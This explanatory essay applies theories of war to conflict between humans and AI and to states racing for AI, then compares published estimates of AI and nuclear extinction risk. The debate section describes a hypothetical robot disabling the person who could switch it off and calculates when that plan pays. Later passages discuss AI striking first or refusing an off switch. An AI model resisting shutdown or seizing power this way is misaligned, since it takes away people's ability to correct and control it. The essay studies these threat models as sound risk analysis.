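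Finally, the assessor should ask what evidence shows that the control works. Operators in aviation and nuclear power write *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as a goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI would be hard. Until AI has such safety cases, surprise shutdown drills, attacks by outside testers and published reports of failures are more convincing than a description of the off switch. The tests should include an order that the system ought to refuse, and whoever runs them should have nothing to gain from the system passing.

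## Separating arguments about AI goals from arguments about human conflict

People on both sides of the AI debate argue from the history of war. Some expect AI to conquer humanity because strong nations have often conquered weak ones. Others reply that people have always been the real danger, and that an AI has no tribe to defend or defeat to avenge. Both comparisons depend on why people fight and which of those reasons an AI could share.

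### Why people fight although war is costly

War destroys things the two sides could have shared. If two countries fight over a province, both would have done better to agree on the final border beforehand and keep their soldiers alive. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fail to reach such agreements. One reason is that some leaders are irrational, and another is that some enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon thought both matter in practice, but he wanted to know whether rational leaders who take all the losses into account could still end up fighting.

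In his example, two sides have to divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if A's share x lies in this range:

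p − c_A < x < p + c_B

A range of deals that both sides prefer to war exists even when one side is much stronger, because the stronger side gets a larger share. People often explain war by the lack of a world government, or by saying that each side expected to gain more than it lost. Neither explains why the two sides passed up a deal that was better for both.

Fearon found two convincing answers. One is that each side has private information about its strength and determination, and a reason to exaggerate both. If both sides feel certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Talking may not help, because a weak side would make the same boasts as a strong one. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian officials badly underestimated Japan's army. The Japanese could not convince them otherwise without revealing how they planned to win, which would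 have made winning harder.

The other answer is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one of them can't credibly promise to keep it later. Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps it for both. A rising side would win with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight.

If the declining side fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it settles, it can get at most the whole prize now, worth 1. In the second period, fighting would be worth nothing to it (0.1 − 0.1 = 0), so the rising side could demand everything. The declining side therefore fights, because settling would give it at most 1 in total.

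| Outcome | Declining side | Rising side |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Treaty that gives the declining side 0.7 in each period | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Best settlement for the declining side that nobody has to enforce | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both sides would do better under the treaty than in a war. But both know from the start that in the second period the rising side would get only 0.3 by keeping the treaty and could get 1.0 by breaking it. War can happen without either side being mistaken or bloodthirsty. Even if the declining side expects no attack, it fights because, as Fearon points out, it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

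German leaders had this kind of fear about Russia in 1914. Russia might gladly have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once its army had grown. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

In the example, war becomes less likely if power shifts less or fighting costs more. If the rising side's later chance of winning were below 0.6, the declining side could expect enough from the second period to settle. It would also settle if war cost each side more than 0.4, even with the full shift in power.

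### Why deterrence works

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Suppose that whichever side attacks first wins 70% of the time, and that each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. Attacking first then has an expected value of 60% of the prize for either side, and no division of the prize can give both sides that much.

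Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has caused many wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought this advantage was great, they didn't reason that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. More often, the temptation to strike first leaves less room for a deal.

Deterrence removes the incentive to attack first. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can destroy an attacker's cities even after losing its own. If a surprise attack would gain the attacker 10 but carries a 5% chance of losing 1,000 to retaliation, the attacker can expect to lose 40. Deterrence can also prevent the war in the two-period example by raising the losses from fighting above 0.4.

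For deterrence to work, the victim must be able to hit back, the attacker must know it, and the attacker must have something it can't bear to lose. Governments nearly always do, because their leaders want to stay alive and have a country left to govern. A suicidal cult might not, and it is much less clear whether an AI system would.

### The objection that people project their own rivalries onto AI

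*Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes Steven Pinker as saying that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal and doesn't supply the goal itself, so a brilliant robot would still need some reason to depose its masters.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. We tend to assume that a clever creature will want to rule because our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them win status and mates. Intelligence doesn't lead to the same behaviour in other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight because only the strongest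 get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador add that AI did not go through natural selection, so it never had to evolve a survival instinct.

They expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they can imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war. But they expect the robots to stay under human command, so people alone would be responsible.

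Natural selection might still act on AI in the future. If systems copied themselves with small changes, the versions that were best at spreading and avoiding deletion would become more common, whatever their designers wanted. A paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* recently warned of such "Evolvable AI". In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much". He and Simon Friederich have compared AI development to animal domestication, in which breeders choose which animals reproduce and favour the docile ones. The comparison fits today's AI products, because companies decide which models to keep. It would not fit systems that copied themselves outside anyone's control, which Boudry and Friederich agree could be very dangerous.

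### Russell's coffee robot

The usual reply to LeCun and Zador is that the argument for AI risk doesn't assume AI has an urge to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this reply in an online exchange with them, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has a button that disables a person who might switch it off. Even without a built-in survival instinct, the robot's best plan for getting the coffee is to press the button, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. The airline's fuel planner gains by disabling its off switch for the same reason.

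LeCun answered that the robot's interest in surviving would end once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought nobody competent would build such a machine without safeguards, any more than they would build a car without brakes. If the safeguards failed, people could add new ones or build a specialised AI to stop the robot. Zador argued that pressing the button was not the best plan, because a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation.

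Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off, and a 5% chance that disabling the person makes others destroy the robot before it gets the coffee. The robot then succeeds 99% of the time if it leaves the person alone and 95% if it disables them. Zador's answer relies on deterrence, so it works only as long as people can hurt the robot. If the robot became powerful enough to cut the risk of retaliation to 0.5%, disabling the person would be the better plan, with a 99.5% chance of success.

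The two sides also drew opposite lessons when LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks. Russell took this as proof that clever people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun took it as proof that they can correct the mistake. Both were right, but the example doesn't show whether people would correct a much more powerful system in time.

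Yoshua Bengio, who joined and summarized the debate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving misalignment, while Russell was not. If the remaining 0.1% meant the death of everyone alive, the expected death toll would be 8 million. Bengio also worried that someone greedy for power might release a dangerous system even if safe designs existed.

Russell's reply refutes the claim that only an evolved urge to dominate could make AI dangerous, but it doesn't show that real systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale. His robot has only one goal, and its designers gave it a button that works without any drawback or risk. Thorstad, who thinks nobody has shown that AI would pursue power that far, notes that most people find world domination unappealing, whatever their chances of achieving it. Alexander Turner's *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*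 found some good points on LeCun and Zador's side, though he mostly agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought that "confusion hangs thick in the air".

The objection does succeed against people who cite wars of conquest as evidence of what AI will do. Many of those wars were fought partly out of pride, revenge or loyalty to a group, and an AI system might have none of these motives. It might also have some of them, since today's models learn from human writing, but that depends on how it is trained, not on the history of war.

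### The two arguments compared

| | Arguments about AI goals | Arguments about human conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the aims | Training, which can produce aims that nobody intended | Evolution, upbringing, interests and politics |
| Shared biology and vulnerability | Very little: software doesn't eat or bleed, and it can copy itself | Both sides need food and shelter, and nearly everyone wants to live |
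| Balance of power | Could shift very quickly and end up completely one-sided | Usually shifts over years or decades |
| Past cases | No war between humans and AI | Many wars, and many more disputes that ended without one |
| Does one side design the other? | Yes, at least at first | No |
| Main remedy | Engineering: training, testing, limits on access, reliable shutdown | Deterrence, treaties and ways to enforce them |

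The biggest difference between an AI and a human enemy is that people design the AI. Developers can choose its goals and repeatedly test the actual system in advance to see how it behaves, which no general has ever been able to do with an enemy army. Both methods are imperfect, but if they work well enough, there will be no opponent to deter.

Deterrence may work poorly against an AI system with goals that people didn't intend. If the system had copies in a dozen countries, it would lose little when people destroyed one of them. People would have to threaten something else it valued, and they might not know what that was. Treaties can restrict what governments and companies build, but they can't bind a system that has no reason to keep an agreement.

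Evidence about human conflict doesn't automatically apply to arguments about AI goals, so examples of what people did to each other are not enough to support a forecast about AI. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in the past five centuries in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. This does not mean that humanity has a 75% chance of war with AI, because in all 16 cases both powers consisted of people and neither had built the other. States settle most of their disputes peacefully, but they usually have much to lose and many ways to hurt each other, so their record is not a reason to expect peace with AI either.

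Another mistake is to treat human conflict as a rebuttal to arguments about AI goals, as in "people are the real threat". If war carried a 3% risk of catastrophe and misaligned AI a 2% risk, the risk from war might be a good reason to work on preventing it, but it would not lower the risk from AI.

### Could humans and AI go to war?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI. He assumes that AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, can anticipate what we will do, and are roughly as powerful as we are. The assumption about power is essential. People don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, and Goldstein accepts that theories of war would no longer apply if AI became that much stronger than us.

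AI systems wouldn't necessarily need a government to fight a war. Goldstein suggests they might pool money and make decisions together online, or fight something like a guerrilla war inside existing countries.

He expects bargaining to go badly, partly because the two sides would probably disagree about who would win. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of military victory from an AI's test scores. There has never been such a war, and some existing weapons would have different effects, since germs and poison gas don't harm software. Many people might also assume that AI will always be docile, and so feel certain of winning and see no reason to negotiate.

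AI would also be the rising side in a commitment problem. Its power could grow as it gained computing resources and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster if it learned to improve itself. People would have a reason to strike before it grew stronger, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to strike first.

Some compromises would shift the balance of power. An AI system that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would people who let the system improve itself. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded tiny islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war.

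Goldstein thinks a war would be hard to limit once it started. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by stopping at lines that both recognise, such as a coastline or the ban on poison gas. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. AI might have no cities, civilians or prisoners, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

Goldstein illustrates this with a game. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Enemies who share familiar rules might be that confident, but humans and AI would have no such rules at first.

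His remedies include measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and designing AI to reason more like people. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. This fits badly with the rest of his analysis, because territory is a source of power and he says that bargains that hand over power tend to be unstable.

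In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Goldstein proposed a different route to peace, letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damage. In their basic model, humanity and a single AI system each decide once whether to attack or ignore the other.

To see how rights could help, suppose peace is worth 3 to each player and mutual attack is worth 1, while attacking a peaceful opponent gives the attacker 4 and the victim 0. With these invented numbers, each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But if the two can trade, and trade adds 2 to what each gets from peace, neither gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, because peace is now worth 5 and a surprise attack only 4. Each player would still have to trust the other not to attack.

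Critics point out that the model treats humanity and AI as single players, although humanity is divided and many AI systems with different owners and goals might exist at once. The model also assumes that the players know everything relevant and choose only once, which leaves out the two problems that Fearon thought most important.

Trade also protects people only while it is worth more to AI than taking what they have. If AI became so powerful that a surprise attack was worth 10 to it and peace only 5, trade wouldn't prevent the attack. Property rights could also help AI to acquire most of the economy legally, which would speed up the gradual loss of human influence. The proposal makes most sense for systems that are too powerful for people to correct but not powerful enough to win a war. For weaker systems, correcting their goals would be safer than trading for their cooperation.

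### States that fight over AI

Countries could go to war over AI even if no AI system developed a dangerous goal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations for war to countries trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Satellites can show the size of a rival's data centres but not what runs inside them, so each country could easily misjudge the other's progress.

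According to the post, the commitment problem is more serious. The post's estimate of the chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage by being the only one with superintelligence is more than 50%. Today, other countries can punish a broken treaty by cutting off trade or military cooperation, but they couldn't punish a country with a decisive advantage. They might therefore attack before it gained that advantage, even if they would happily have accepted a reliable promise to share the benefits.

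Nuclear weapons mean that such an attack would bring very heavy losses, but in Fearon's model losses matter only relative to the prize. Suppose that war in the two-period example would inflict losses of 40 units on each side. If the prize is worth 50 per period, the losses equal 0.8 of that value, and the declining side settles. If leaders come to believe that superintelligence will decide who runs the world, they might value the prize at 400 per period. The same losses then equal 0.1 of that value, and the declining side fights. Telling leaders that the winner of the AI race will take everything could therefore make war more likely, even if the claim is false.

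Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a country racing for superintelligence risks losing the race, starting a war or losing control of the AI. They also gave several reasons to doubt that a country would attack to stop a rival's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either bombing the other's data centres over what looks like harmless research.

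The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a country might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly building better AI. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

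One fear is that AI could remove the threat of retaliation by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a perfect missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon himself doubts this, because countries could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Others expect spies to erode any lead quickly. These are good reasons to think deterrence would survive, but a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might still be quick to fire in a crisis.

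A war over AI would be a human conflict caused by AI, so an assessor could list it under either heading but should count it only once. Its remedies are mostly political. Countries could let each other inspect their most capable systems, though the LessWrong post warns that learning more about a rival's progress might alarm them. The post also suggests better lie detection for checking leaders' promises, and AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, and Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, as the United States did during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about technology that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

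### AI in military command

AI could also make a war more likely to start by accident or to escalate. The faster weapons and warning systems work, the less time leaders have to check a report or call the other side. A country that feared losing its missiles in a first strike might let AI decide when to launch them. Rendall and colleagues mention a precedent, the Soviet "dead hand" system for automating the decision to launch.

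Software that makes such decisions could miss things that people grasp intuitively, or an enemy might deceive it. A country might also enter a crisis expecting to win a war it would lose, because hackers had compromised its systems without its knowledge. Keeping a person in charge helps less if that person has two minutes to decide and has learned to trust the machine.

AI could also make war less likely. It doesn't get tired or frightened, and it might correct misunderstandings that would otherwise lead to a fight. It could help inspectors check that countries are keeping arms control agreements, which would directly ease the commitment problem. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war overall will depend on what militaries use it for, such as giving leaders a clearer picture of a crisis or shortening the time they have to think about it.

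US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, because automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

A promise of this kind is also hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether an officer is making decisions or just approving the software's recommendations, and a country could change the software overnight. Each government would have to trust its rivals to keep people in charge during a crisis, when handing decisions to a faster machine would be most tempting.

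## Estimating how likely each catastrophe is

To rank catastrophes, an assessor needs to know how likely each one is as well as how it could happen. Published estimates of likelihood vary enormously. Two estimates of the risk that nuclear war causes human extinction differ by a factor of more than a million, and estimates for AI range from almost zero to almost certain. Much of the disagreement comes from how people made their estimates.

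### Where the probabilities come from

The simplest method is to use a *base rate*, which is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. Countries used nuclear weapons in war in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023, which gives a rate of about 1.3% a year. That rate is based on a single case and doesn't indicate how large the next nuclear war would be. Base rates are more useful for conventional wars, because there have been many, and for natural disasters. The human genus has survived for so long that natural causes probably have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending it in any year. No such record exists for rapid man-made warming or for AI that is more capable than people.

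Assessors who have no record of a given catastrophe can use the record of something similar, but their estimate then depends on which comparison they choose, and no data can settle which one is right. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a yearly extinction risk of one in a million. Someone who thinks of AI as a more capable species moving into our habitat will estimate a much higher risk, and someone who thinks of it as one more invention will estimate a lower one.

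Another method is to model a causal chain and multiply the probabilities of its steps. This works fairly well for climate change, where researchers can estimate how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause, and how much harm the warming will do. They have good evidence on emissions and warming, but much less on whether extreme warming could bring down civilisation. Carlsmith's six premises about AI also form a chain, but all of his probabilities are judgements.

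Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect judgements from many people and can cover any threat, including one that has never happened. A survey usually takes a few minutes of each person's time, while a tournament pays people to think for longer, argue with each other and be accurate. People can check a forecast about next year's harvest soon enough to learn from it, but not a forecast about extinction by 2100.

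### Six in a trillion

An analyst who works on feeding people after disasters combined two of these methods to estimate the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war between 2025 and 2050. The causal chain had three steps: a 1.31% chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon, a 4.22% chance that the world then can't grow enough food, and a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage leads to extinction.

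0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The analyst also used the death tolls of past wars to estimate how often a war would kill everyone, and got an even smaller number, 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) is 5.9 × 10⁻¹², or about six in a trillion.

The estimated chance of nuclear use is reasonable, since it comes from an online forecasting community and nearly matches the base rate. The one-in-a-million figure is much weaker because it comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, which reflects the risk in an ordinary year rather than during a worldwide famine. A scientist who models nuclear winter guessed that the largest soot case would carry an extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The averaging method also matters, since an ordinary average of the two results would be nearly 50 times higher than the geometric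 mean.

An estimate this small is also only as reliable as the method behind it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the whole approach is wrong and that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10 million a year, about 17,000 times the original estimate. The analyst anticipated this objection and replied that, judging by history, extinction by war still looks astronomically unlikely. In the famine models, about a billion people survive even the worst case, which supports the view that extinction is very unlikely but not a figure as precise as six in a trillion.

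### Ord's estimates

The best-known figures for comparing these threats come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

- unaligned AI: 1 in 10;
- engineered pandemics: 1 in 30;
- nuclear war: 1 in 1,000;
- climate change: 1 in 1,000.

His total, including other risks, was 1 in 6. These were personal judgements based on reading the research and talking to specialists. For AI, he estimated a roughly 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. He rated nuclear war much lower because he knew of no scientifically established way for today's arsenals to cause extinction.

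Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics from about 1% to 10%, so he could easily have ranked those two in the wrong order. The risk from nuclear war would be at most 0.3%, still well below the risk from AI.

In a talk in early 2024, Ord said that the existential risk from climate change had fallen. The world was no longer heading for the highest-emission scenario, and scientists had narrowed the range of warming likely to follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. Ord pointed out that efforts to cut emissions had reduced the risk, while the research on warming had shown that the risk was already lower than people had feared.

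Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was close to expiring, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had stopped its funding. The evidence on pandemic risk was mixed. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions but also shown that scientists could produce a vaccine within a year. Language models might help more people make dangerous viruses.

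AI had changed the most. *The Precipice* had focused mainly on agents that learn by pursuing rewards in games and simulations. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn a great deal about human values from what people have written. Ord thought the problem of making AI care about those values remained. He also worried that the largest companies in the world were now in the race to build advanced AI.

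### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on how much participants contributed and how accurate their forecasts were.

It is difficult to reward accurate forecasts of human extinction, because a forecaster who correctly predicted it wouldn't be alive to be paid. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposed a partial solution called *reciprocal scoring*. For questions about dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who best predicted the others' forecasts got the highest scores. The method is meant to make people think carefully about the evidence if they expect everyone else to do so. But if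 everyone makes the same error, it rewards people for expecting that error.

The participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. According to a summary Williams wrote with the institute, they then joined teams, discussed their differences and wrote a shared document with the best arguments for the team's median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations. On AI, the teams raised familiar arguments, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places, though some added that a catastrophe would only have to happen once.

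In another summary for the institute, Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. In the tournament, catastrophe meant the death of 10% of humanity, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
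| Natural disease | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The last column is only a rough guide, because dividing one group median by another doesn't give any particular forecaster's view. The disease figures are less reliable than the others. They come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

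The AI experts' estimates for AI were much higher, at 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, also far above the superforecasters' estimate. Among both experts and superforecasters, the figure for extinction from AI was about five times the figure for extinction from nuclear war. The two groups disagreed far more about how large the risks are than about which of these two threats is more likely to cause extinction. This fits the finding that people who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others.

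Few participants in the tournament changed their minds during four months of discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published account of the tournament, suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions so distant that nobody would ever show them to be wrong. Some participants gave more practical explanations, complaining that reading everyone's notes took hours and that feedback could take more than a week to arrive.

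The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This is weak evidence that better forecasters worry less, because the top fifth of experts included only five people, and the superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with each other for years.

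The experts weren't a random sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major risk. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who took such risks most seriously.

In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", rather than percentages. Professional forecasters would probably be swayed less, but nobody had tested how much less.

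### Checking the forecasters

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had badly underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

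Across all subjects, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about extinction. So far, the results give no reason to prefer the experts' estimate of 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

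Faster progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human workers arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Most of the gap therefore remains even if both groups assume such AI is coming.

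*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how, in 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups were closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of their disagreement seems to be about whether disaster could come this century.

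The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the closest thing to a new tournament, a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public conducted in May and June 2026. The survey asked for forecasts under different assumptions about how fast AI would improve by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains an assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

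| Median expert forecast of a catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the chance by 2100 at 6%. In the rapid scenario, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, so AI accounted for most of the estimated risk. These figures are for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, so they aren't comparable with the 2022 forecasts of extinction.

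### What AI researchers and company staff believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so the median does not reflect a consensus.

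Only about 15% of the people contacted took part in the survey, and a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried had been less likely to open it. If so, the true median is lower. The survey is also three years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. That result doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, because someone could hold that view whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%.

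Some people inside the AI companies are much more worried. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

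Hubinger probably knows things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take him seriously. But his post gave no calculation that anyone could check, and people who choose to work on AI safety were probably worried about AI before they started. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

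Axios quotes Yann LeCun as calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and Grey and Segerie list his estimate as below 0.01%. The superforecasters agree with his ordering if a nuclear holocaust means a war that kills more than a tenth of humanity, though their 4% for nuclear war is only about twice their 2.13% for AI. If it means extinction, they disagree, because they thought AI was the more likely cause.

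The six-in-a-trillion estimate makes the second reading even harder to defend. At that yearly rate, the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 is about 1 in 2 billion, and the second reading would require extinction from AI to be even less likely. The analyst who made the estimate guessed that the yearly risk of extinction from AI was 1 in 100,000, more than a million times the yearly risk from nuclear war.

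### Converting between time horizons

Hubinger's 10% covers a decade, while the tournament experts' 3% covers the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. If the risk is the same every year, the total probability P over n years and the yearly probability r are related like this:

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, so r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For the experts, r = 1 − 0.97^(1/78), or about 0.04% a year. For Hubinger, it is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. If Hubinger's rate stayed constant, the chance of extinction between 2026 and 2100 would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. Multiplying 10% by 7.4 decades would give 74%, which is too high because each decade's 10% risk applies only if humanity has survived the earlier decades.

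| Estimate | Outcome | Original figure | Constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, AI | Extinction | More than 10% in 10 years | More than 1 in 95 |
| Ord, AI | Existential catastrophe | 10% in 100 years | 1 in 950 |
| Tournament experts, AI | Extinction | 3% in 78 years | 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters, AI | Extinction | 0.38% in 78 years | 1 in 20,000 |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | Extinction | 0.074% in 78 years | 1 in 105,000 |
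| Food analyst, nuclear war | Extinction | 6 in a trillion a year | 1 in 170 billion |

A constant rate is a fair first guess for something like an asteroid strike, but it is doubtful for AI. The danger depends on what AI can do, which changes quickly, and on whether people learn to control it. Suppose the risk is 10% in the coming decade, 5% in the next, and 1% in each decade after that because the worst problems have been solved. The total risk by 2100 is then 19%, compared with 54% if the risk stayed at 10% per decade.

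The yearly risk in the tournament forecasts also changed over time. The superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so nearly all of their risk came in the second half of the century. Applying their average of 1 in 20,000 a year to the 2020s would overstate their forecast for those years by a factor of almost 400. The AI experts gave 0.02%, 1.1% and 3% for the same dates. Their yearly risk was highest between 2030 and 2050, at about 0.05%, and then fell slightly.

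Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the long-run total. Someone might put the risk for the coming decade at 10% because they think the risk is equally likely to be 20% every decade or zero every decade. Their total risk by 2100 is about 40%. Each decade that passes safely should make them more confident that the risk is zero.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

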